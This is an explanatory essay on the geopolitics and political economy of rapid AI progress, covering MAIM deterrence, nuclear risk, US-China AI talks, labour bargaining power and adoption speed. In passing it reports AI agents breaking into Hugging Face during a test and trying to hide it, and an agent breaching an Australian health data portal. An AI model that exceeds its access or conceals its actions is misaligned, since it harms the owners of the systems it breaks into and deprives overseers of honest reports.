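A state could try to protect its project by burying it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the kind of national project that Aschenbrenner predicted for the same reasons. They add that satellites could easily spot a large compound in the desert, and that many of the best researchers it would need are Chinese citizens.

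They don't expect this balance to maintain itself. Each side would have to know which steps the other was prepared to take, so that it didn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both should develop better cyberattacks, so that they needn't resort to missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They should agree not to fortify these data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They would also need some form of inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots.

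### Whether rivals would notice in time, and what they would do

MAIM can work only if rivals notice a jump in AI progress while they can still stop it. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. Anthropic and METR struggled to measure how much Anthropic's research had sped up, even with the company's internal data. A foreign intelligence service might steal the same data, but would find it no easier to interpret.

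Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about who was ahead. A government that wrongly believed its rival was ahead could start a needless war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

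Even with perfect information, rivals would have to decide when to act. In nuclear deterrence the trigger is an attack, which is hard to miss. Research automation happens gradually, and no single month of Anthropic's progress in 2026 marked the start of a bid for world dominance. If rivals acted at the level of automation Anthropic has already reached, they would have to attack ordinary commercial work. If they waited until AI did all the research, they would have about 17 months, in the worked example at the start, before progress reached ten times today's pace. They might spend much of that time arguing about whether AI was doing all the research.

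Hendrycks and colleagues say that one rival believing a project is too risky is enough for the project to be attacked. This makes the threat broader but vaguer, and a developer can't stay below a limit it doesn't know. By November 2026 Anthropic was publicly treating its own threshold for accelerated research as crossed, and no government had openly responded with a threat. The lack of an open threat is weak evidence against MAIM, because successful covert sabotage might look like a series of hardware failures.

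The attacks most likely to work are also the least believable as threats. A cyberattack that delayed the leader by three months would cancel a three-month lead, but the leader could repair the damage, and its rival would have to keep launching successful attacks. Missiles could do more lasting damage, but firing them at American or Chinese territory would risk nuclear war. So far, states have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries without nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian sites in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

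Better security would make this problem worse. Aschenbrenner and others want AI developers to protect their models against Chinese spies, but MAIM relies on those developers remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Security that stops spies from stealing a model would also hinder hacking and sabotage, the mildest ways of slowing its development. If frontier projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

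A leader might still gamble that a limited strike would stay limited. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of leading to a nuclear war that destroys 90% of everything, and otherwise destroys 5%. The expected loss is about 14%, less than the 20% in the example where a sudden fall in power leads to war. This calculation exaggerates the temptation, because governments don't simply average their own destruction with other outcomes. But it shows that nuclear weapons deter a limited attack only to the extent that the attacker expects it to escalate.

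The overtaken state could also take more risks with its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of it if the alternative was losing to a rival. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere.

### Whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

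A country that is far behind its rivals in everything else can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, as long as its rivals believe that some of those weapons would survive a first strike. This is why countries put them on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could undermine deterrence if it found the submarines and launchers, made missile defences reliable, or disabled the communications leaders use to give orders.

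Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish weapons that would give a state great advantages but leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as advanced drones or a cyberattack on a country's entire infrastructure, from weapons that would remove deterrence altogether. Only a state with the second kind would have a complete monopoly on power.

Fearon doubts that AI could do this. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in a 2025 volume from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, that countermeasures could defeat such weapons and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country has 500 warheads, and its enemy destroys 95% of them in a surprise attack and shoots down 90% of the rest. Two or three warheads would still get through. Raising both figures to 99% would reduce the expected number to 0.05, but the attacker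 would have to trust a system that nobody had used in a real war.

The necessary equipment would also take time to build. A superintelligence might design better sensors in a week, but someone would still have to place them throughout the oceans, and factories would have to build thousands of interceptors. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system needs much less hardware, so it is probably the fastest way for a sudden advance in software to threaten deterrence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

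Deterrence can become less stable even if the weapons never work. A government that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike may plan to launch at the first warning. It might also automate the launch decision to make retaliation certain. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for this purpose, known as the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. AI still makes mistakes that people wouldn't, and enemies can manipulate it, so automating launch decisions would add another way for a war to start by accident.

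In Powell's model, if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning, waiting shifts power towards its rival, which could attack first instead. When war destroys 20% of everything, peace breaks down between patient states if attacking first raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with being attacked. When war destroys 90%, no advantage is large enough to break the peace. The danger comes from a weapon that would both give a large advantage to the side that strikes first and make war much less destructive, as a successful disarming strike would.

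AI could also reduce some of these risks. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help states verify arms control agreements and make fewer mistakes in a crisis. These benefits would take years of negotiation and testing, but fear of a first strike could spread within days of a rumour.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before the presidents' summit in Washington in September 2026, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China announced the same arrangements a day later but called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the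 two countries to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to meet again in November.

The incident channel could help with accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the nearly 700 agents, built with OpenAI models, that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what they had done. If a similar group broke into a Chinese developer's systems, China's government would have to work out whether the break-in was an accident or sabotage. A prompt American warning might resolve the question, if China believed it.

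The US and Chinese governments have to decide what counts as an incident before they can use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

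Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". Without a text, it is unclear which actions count as major or whether approving a machine's recommendation counts as human involvement.

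None of this addresses the problem that Fearon describes. A hotline helps governments that misunderstand each other, but the declining state in his model fully understands its rival. It would want a believable promise that the winner of the race won't use its advantage, and the American government is saying nearly the opposite. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and Bessent said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead".

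American chip policy also aims to widen the gap. Four days before Bessent's remarks, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that China may still buy Nvidia's older, weaker H200 chip but is ordering few. Restricting chips is the opposite of the compensation that European powers once used to calm their rivals, though supporters of the policy would say that China might use better chips to overtake the United States.

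China's leaders talk less about winning. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that at the September summit Xi spoke of managing the rivalry and of a shared responsibility to develop AI for good. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their enemies.

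Whether China would strike or threaten may depend more on its view of its own prospects than on either country's speeches. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to catch up has good reason to invest in AI and avoid war. It would have less reason to be patient if a rival's sudden progress convinced it that catching up was impossible, so a rapidly growing gap could be more dangerous than a large, stable one.

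### States that are neither the United States nor China

Most governments would be overtaken in a fast takeoff whichever country won. Trump suggested in November that no other country was close to the two leading ones. Other states' positions would depend on whether they had nuclear weapons, something the AI industry needed, or neither.

Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no AI developer to match the American leaders. If AI threatened nuclear deterrence, they would have the most to lose and little AI to defend themselves with. Some might also be more willing to sabotage a leading project. MAIM is mutual between the United States and China because each has data centres the other could attack. Russia has far fewer, so its rivals would have to threaten to retaliate against other targets, and a dispute about AI could quickly widen.

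Taiwan and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, have essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives them bargaining power but also makes them targets. Hendrycks and colleagues include chip factories among the places that saboteurs might attack. If China decided it had to slow American AI, it could disrupt Taiwan's factories without striking American territory. This would do little to stop an intelligence explosion already running on existing chips, so China would have to act before it knew whether one was coming. Countries that host large American data centres would face a similar danger, since a rival might consider them safer to attack than Texas or Virginia.

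Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a place in the supply chain would mostly depend on whoever sold them AI. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic showed how quickly that supply could stop, even for allies. While the two superpowers have comparable systems, a smaller country can threaten to switch from one to the other. It would lose that option if one of them won the race.

The US government has raised the possibility that AI could permanently change the ranking of countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising economies pulled away from the rest, and says the administration wants "global dominance through technology exports". A country could fall behind peacefully in this way, by being outgrown as Davidson describes.

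Smaller states also have no part in the arrangements between Washington and Beijing. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals, but the new incident channel connects only the United States and China. A third country attacked by a runaway system would have to find out on its own whose system it was, then persuade a foreign government or company to turn it off.

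## The view that workers and voters would lose their bargaining power

The leaders of whichever country or company came out ahead in a fast takeoff would still have to deal with their own people. Workers can strike, taxpayers fund the state, soldiers and officials carry out its orders, and angry crowds can make a country ungovernable. AI could weaken all four sources of bargaining power, and some researchers doubt that elections and legal rights would remain effective for long without them.

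### Why rulers gave people the vote

In the nineteenth century, most Western countries extended the vote to poorer people, who then used it to redistribute the elite's money. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites agreed to this to prevent revolution. They could have promised the poor higher spending instead, but the threat of revolution came and went, and elites could easily break such a promise once the threat had passed. With the vote, poor people could keep claiming their share even when revolution was unlikely.

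Suppose a revolution would leave the poor with an income of 30 a year. The elite will pay them up to 50 a year to stay calm, but only in years when revolution is possible. If it is possible every year, the poor can count on 50 and have no reason to revolt. If it is possible in only one year out of four, the payments average 12.5 a year, so the poor do better by revolting while they can. To prevent that, the elite has to offer something that lasts, such as the vote.

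This is the same commitment problem that Fearon found between states, and AI could put workers in the position of the declining state. If people expected robots to make revolt impossible within a year, they would have little reason to trust promises of future payments and good reason to use their power while they still had it. The vote might also become less secure. Voting rights are a believable commitment because they are hard to take back, but that is partly because people would resist and soldiers might refuse to stop them.

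The historical evidence supports part of this theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. For Britain's Reform Act of 1832, Aidt and Franck measured the threat of revolution in each constituency. They found that political violence influenced the general election of 1831, which was essential to the reform's success. But when members of parliament voted on the bill, they responded to petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations, and violence made no difference.

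Workers' organisations also grew fairly steadily. The average vote for left-wing parties in Europe rose from 4.7% in the early 1880s to 33% in the 1940s, so elites may have been responding more to a lasting rise in workers' strength than to temporary threats. Signing a petition or joining a party doesn't require a job, which offers some hope to people who lose their jobs to AI. But unions and workers' parties recruited heavily in workplaces, and people who no longer worked together would need another way to organise.

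### What oil states suggest about governments that don't need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its argument on states funded by oil, the closest existing examples of governments that can do without their people's work. A government that depends on taxing its people has a reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts, because these make people more productive. A government that can sell oil has much less reason to, and many resource-rich countries have stayed poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government and large company the same incentives, which they call the *intelligence curse*.

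Where governments get their revenue could indicate whether workers and voters are losing bargaining power. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries began to get shares as large as these oil revenues from AI companies and the firms that use AI, their governments would be losing a reason to invest in people.

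Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may always want human teachers, for example. But Drago and Laine argue that a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools.

Oil states differ widely, however, in how well their people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people are still very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion, so he had good reason to improve his people's lives.

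Fear can therefore make rulers generous even if they don't need taxpayers. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would have this effect on a government with advanced AI. Such a government could spot nearly every plot against it, and cheap drones might defeat any uprising. A ruler who made concessions under threat could also withdraw them once the threat was gone.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. A study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not. Today's democracies would likewise enter a takeoff with their institutions already in place. But Norway still needed its people, who did most of the country's work, paid much of its tax and staffed its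 army and ministries. AI could replace them in all of these roles, and unlike oil it wouldn't run out.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

The intelligence curse doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Drago and Laine expect progress to speed up gradually, robotics to be the bottleneck in transforming the physical economy, and several powerful AI developers to coexist. They describe companies replacing staff from the bottom up. A firm first stops hiring junior employees because AI does their work for less. As the systems improve, it lays off more experienced people, often during a recession, until only the top executives are left, and they too may eventually be replaced.

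*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI deliberately seeking power. People influence institutions deliberately, it says, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because institutions can't function unless people take part. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, workers receive around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work.

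If AI did the work, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. States would face similar pressure from rival states. Each change would also make the next one easier, because companies that profited from replacing workers could use some of the money to lobby against limits on AI, and a government that relied on those companies for tax would be inclined to listen. People might lose influence even before AI could do their jobs, because students avoid professions they expect to disappear and employers stop training people for them.

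Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the protests, political movements and changes of attitude that might slow the slide towards disaster. He also points out that people act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of superintelligence could therefore cause a political upheaval before anyone has built it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

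This criticism is fair, since industrial workers did organise against much smaller changes. But it shows only that people would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that resistance would fail because the people resisting would have less and less that anyone needed. A slow change would give workers and voters more time to organise, though it might never produce an event alarming enough to unite them.

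### What happens to wages and wealth when machines replace workers

Economists have debated the narrower question of how AI would divide income between workers and owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to operate them. As owners accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable. Advanced AI and robots could end this, because machines that can operate themselves stay useful however many there are.

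The disagreement depends on how easily machines can stand in for workers, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose workers now get 60% of national income (their *labour share*) and owners 40%. If the amount of machinery per worker rises k-fold, a standard formula gives

owners' income ÷ workers' income = (40 ÷ 60) × k^(1 − 1/σ)

When σ is below 1, more machinery raises the workers' share, and when σ is above 1, it lowers it. The same model also gives the average wage and how much output would fall if every worker stopped work. After a thousandfold rise in machinery per worker, the results are:

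| σ | Labour share | Average wage | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99% | 3.5 times today's | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 16 times today's | 100% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 21 times today's | 34% |

Wages rise most and workers' bargaining power falls most in the bottom row. Workers could be twenty times richer and still find it much harder to make anyone listen to them, because with σ at 1.5, a general strike would cut output by 94% before the machines multiplied but only by about a third afterwards.

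Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not been highly substitutable for workers in the United States. Piketty's theory, however, requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) to have been above 1 all along. Trammell and Patel expect AI to raise σ above 1 eventually, but do not predict when.

Wages could also fall if AI workers multiplied much faster than land and energy, which the table's formula leaves out, because of the extra competition. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive before 2045.

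Most people own too little to make up for lost wages. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest it might reach about 0.95 after full automation. If the rich went on saving more and finding better investments, it would keep rising.

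*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) examines two of their claims: that the labour share will fall to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht complains that the several questions involved are hard to keep track of, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. If machines wear out quickly, owners have to spend much of their income replacing them, so they are less rich than their share of income suggests. And as long as machines still need workers, a tax that discourages investment also holds down wages.

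thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, has a broader complaint, that economic debates about AI often rest on assumptions nobody has stated. One important assumption in Trammell and Patel's essay is that people will go on owning the capital. A member of Kulveit's team argued in a comment on the essay that AI systems would probably end up with nearly all of it, because they would understand a fast-changing economy far better than human investors.

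Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about politics than about markets. They think redistribution would become easier as long as democracy lasted, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. The main obstacle is that owners of capital can invest in other countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax on capital, and the investor then puts all new money in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the one that raised its tax. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year. Faster growth would therefore give governments less time to agree on a common tax.

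They also question whether political power has to come from being useful, and suggest it could come from being "sufficient for destruction", since AI might let more people cause serious harm, for example by engineering a virus. The commenter from Kulveit's team found this unconvincing. A virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and if the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to control its population more tightly. The proposal also wouldn't share power widely, because it gives the most power to the people most willing to kill.

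### When a strike still works

A strike works because it costs the employer money. If AI can immediately replace part of the strikers' output, the employer loses only the rest. If AI replaces 90% of it, a strike that would have cost $10 million a day costs $1 million, and the employer can hold out ten times as long for the same total loss.

This assumes that the employer can sell the part AI produces. Suppose instead that a product takes ten steps, AI can do nine of them, and the product can't be sold without the tenth. If AI replaced 950 of the 1,000 workers, the 50 who do the tenth step could still halt production as completely as all 1,000 could before. But this would do little for the 950 unless the 50 went on strike on their behalf, and the employer could afford to pay 50 people very well not to strike.

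Something similar happened in London in 1986. Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company had secretly equipped a new printing plant in Wapping, where computers made much of the printers' work unnecessary. When about 6,000 workers went on strike, the company dismissed them and moved production to Wapping. It still needed journalists, and it offered them £2,000 a year more and private health insurance to work there. Most went, and the papers kept appearing. The strike collapsed after about a year.

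American dockworkers did much better because they bargained before the machines arrived. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. Automation, the hardest issue, took until January to settle. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on full automation but lets employers introduce some semi-automated equipment in return for job guarantees. In 1960, a different dockworkers' union on the West Coast had instead allowed new machinery in return for about $5 million a year from employers, which went into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

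After 148 days on strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won rules that stopped studios from making them use AI. Studios had no other way at the time to get good scripts in quantity, so *a* was close to zero.

In all of these disputes, the strikers' bargaining power depended on how much the employer could produce without them on the day they walked out. A union that waits until AI can do the work has little to bargain with, but one that bargains early, though it may get a good contract, has to negotiate over technology that doesn't exist yet. The screenwriters' contract began less than a year after ChatGPT's release and lasted less than three years. If *a* rose from 0.2 to 0.9 during a contract, a strike at the end of it would cost the employer an eighth as much as a strike at the start.

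### Why speed matters for labour politics

Labour politics moves slowly. A worker may need two to four years to retrain for a skilled job, unions renegotiate contracts every few years, and parties often write new programmes only for elections. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that platforms already use AI to change pay, hiring and monitoring faster than workers can organise a response. In a takeoff that lasted months, AI might become able to do a job before a worker had finished retraining for it.

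Even elections might come too late. The United States holds national elections every two years, so a six-month takeoff starting at a random time would have a one in four chance of including one. In the example at the start, automated research took 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. A takeoff of that length would have about a 70% chance of including an election. Voters would still need candidates who understood what was happening and had a plan.

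On the other hand, a sudden shock could temporarily strengthen workers' political influence. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht cites the dockworkers, whose small union blocked port automation even though its supporters could point to large economic gains and to rival countries that already had automated ports. Leicht expects AI to create many "AI longshoremen" among programmers, analysts and other office workers. These workers are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers, and they live all over the country. They also know how to write to a newspaper, sue an employer or run a campaign.

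Leicht thinks AI companies are wrong to assume that their political support will last. He compares AI with nuclear power, which both superpowers backed in the 1950s but which stalled in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident. An accident, a change of government or fear about jobs could turn voters against AI just as quickly. When he wrote, the technology industry had openly allied itself with the Republicans, and he expected the Democrats to find opposition to AI an attractive cause. Even someone who wants AI to spread as fast as possible should therefore offer displaced workers more than a promise that the economy as a whole will gain.

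Leicht's argument and the intelligence curse are compatible if they describe different stages. Just after a jump in AI capability, office workers would have lost their economic value but not their votes, savings or connections, which they could use to demand lasting protection. Without that protection, they might have much less influence ten years later, when governments got most of their revenue from AI companies.

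A jump in software would also leave many workers indispensable for a time. Soldiers, electricians, nurses and dockworkers do physical work, and AI can't replace them until factories have built enough robots. Their bargaining power might even grow, because AI companies would need electricians to build data centres and governments would need police officers to deal with protests. Trammell and Patel note that labour's share of income could rise as long as some important work still needs people. How long this lasted would depend on how fast robots multiplied. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether one firm could outgrow the world because of the same uncertainty.

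### What the labour market shows so far

AI has not caused general unemployment. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies through 2025 and part of 2026 and describes the evidence as mixed. Studies of the whole economy found relatively stable employment. But in the industries most exposed to AI, firms hired fewer junior employees, while senior employment held steady or grew.

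One of the best-known of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. This looks like the first stage of the process Drago and Laine describe, in which companies stop hiring junior workers before they dismiss anyone. The decline would also fit a milder explanation, in which companies use AI for simple tasks and resume hiring young people once they find other work for them.

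Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI raised the productivity of the least experienced workers most, narrowing the gap with experienced workers. But people in those studies used AI as a tool. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the benefit would survive a switch to agents that do whole jobs with little supervision, and most of the evidence they review predates such agents.

Evidence from the division of national income is equally uncertain. Workers' share in the United States stayed near 60% for over a century, but Trammell and Patel note that the owners' share has recently risen, to as much as 44% of income in American business outside farming. The increase is small compared with the changes they predict, and doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

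None of these figures could rule out a sudden loss of bargaining power. Employment statistics count people who have jobs, and employers may keep staff for months after AI could replace them. The leverage of a strike depends on how much of the work AI could do immediately if staff walked out, which no official statistic measures.

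## The view that slow adoption would give institutions time

A jump in AI capability can change wages, elections or wars only if people use the new systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption will be slow enough for institutions to respond. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think it could eventually automate most intellectual tasks. But Narayanan expects this to take decades, as he explains in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

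The argument is about how quickly AI has effects, not how quickly models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff, but claim that the effects would be slow even if AI research sped up enormously.

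### Why each step takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four steps. The examples below are from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations |
| Products | An AI code editor | Developers have to make the model reliable and useful for a particular job |
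| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn new habits |
| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations and laws have to change, often together |

Self-driving cars show how slow the second step can be. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let them collect more realistic data, which further improved their driving. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of road tests only a little without endangering people.

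The last step, reorganisation, is the hardest to predict. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows its drawbacks, and a better AI model can't fix that by itself. Reorganisation may also achieve less than people hope. For example, if AI makes the lawyers on both sides of a dispute more productive, they may produce more arguments for each other to answer.

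### What the adoption figures show

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from software that helps make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of abuse. They reviewed about 50 such uses and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because complex models' behavior is hard to anticipate. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

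*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Because the survey looks back over three years, its results partly reflect the effects of older and weaker systems.

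Software is a harder test for the slow-adoption view, because AI is especially good at coding and programmers adopted it early. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the engineers estimated that they were only about four times as productive. Lines of code are a crude measure, since AI may write more of them than a job needs. But the gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't limiting the overall pace, since someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

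They also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But this example also weakens their case for slow adoption, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically after a single product change, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

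These figures cannot show how quickly people would adopt AI that could do a whole job unaided. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and three *AI 2027* scenario authors agree that adoption will be gradual until AI can do virtually everything people can. Both sides therefore expected slow adoption in 2026.

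### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

Institutions would have more time if AI research weren't about to accelerate on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. In their model, this happens when

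returns to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the first factor, r, at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. For the product to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

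There is almost no direct evidence about that middle factor, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points comes to 9% per point, well below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

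Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them and faster coding alone doesn't speed up the experiments that research also needs. But they expect the return to rise as models improve, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result is also sensitive to r. If r is 1.5, the threshold falls to about 10%, and if r is 1.9, it falls to 8%, which is below their estimate. Anthropic staff later reported a twelvefold gain to METR. If that gain came from a model less than about seven points better than the one behind the fourfold figure, the most recent gains would be above the 15% threshold. But METR gave the staff's figure very little weight.

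An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI research needs skill at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and this skill may not carry over to managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and software might then advance extraordinarily fast while most of the economy changed slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

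Political resistance could slow AI further. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress keeps depending on more compute, even small delays in selling AI would reduce the revenue that pays for that compute.

But Cunningham and colleagues think that if the loop did become self-sustaining, regulators, legislatures and courts might fall behind, and political elites might gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture institutions. Even a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or countries. Their paper therefore supports the slow-adoption view for the present but not for a fast takeoff.

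### What slow adoption would mean for power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A company with by far the most intelligent AI could still have little power if it needed other people's permission to use it.

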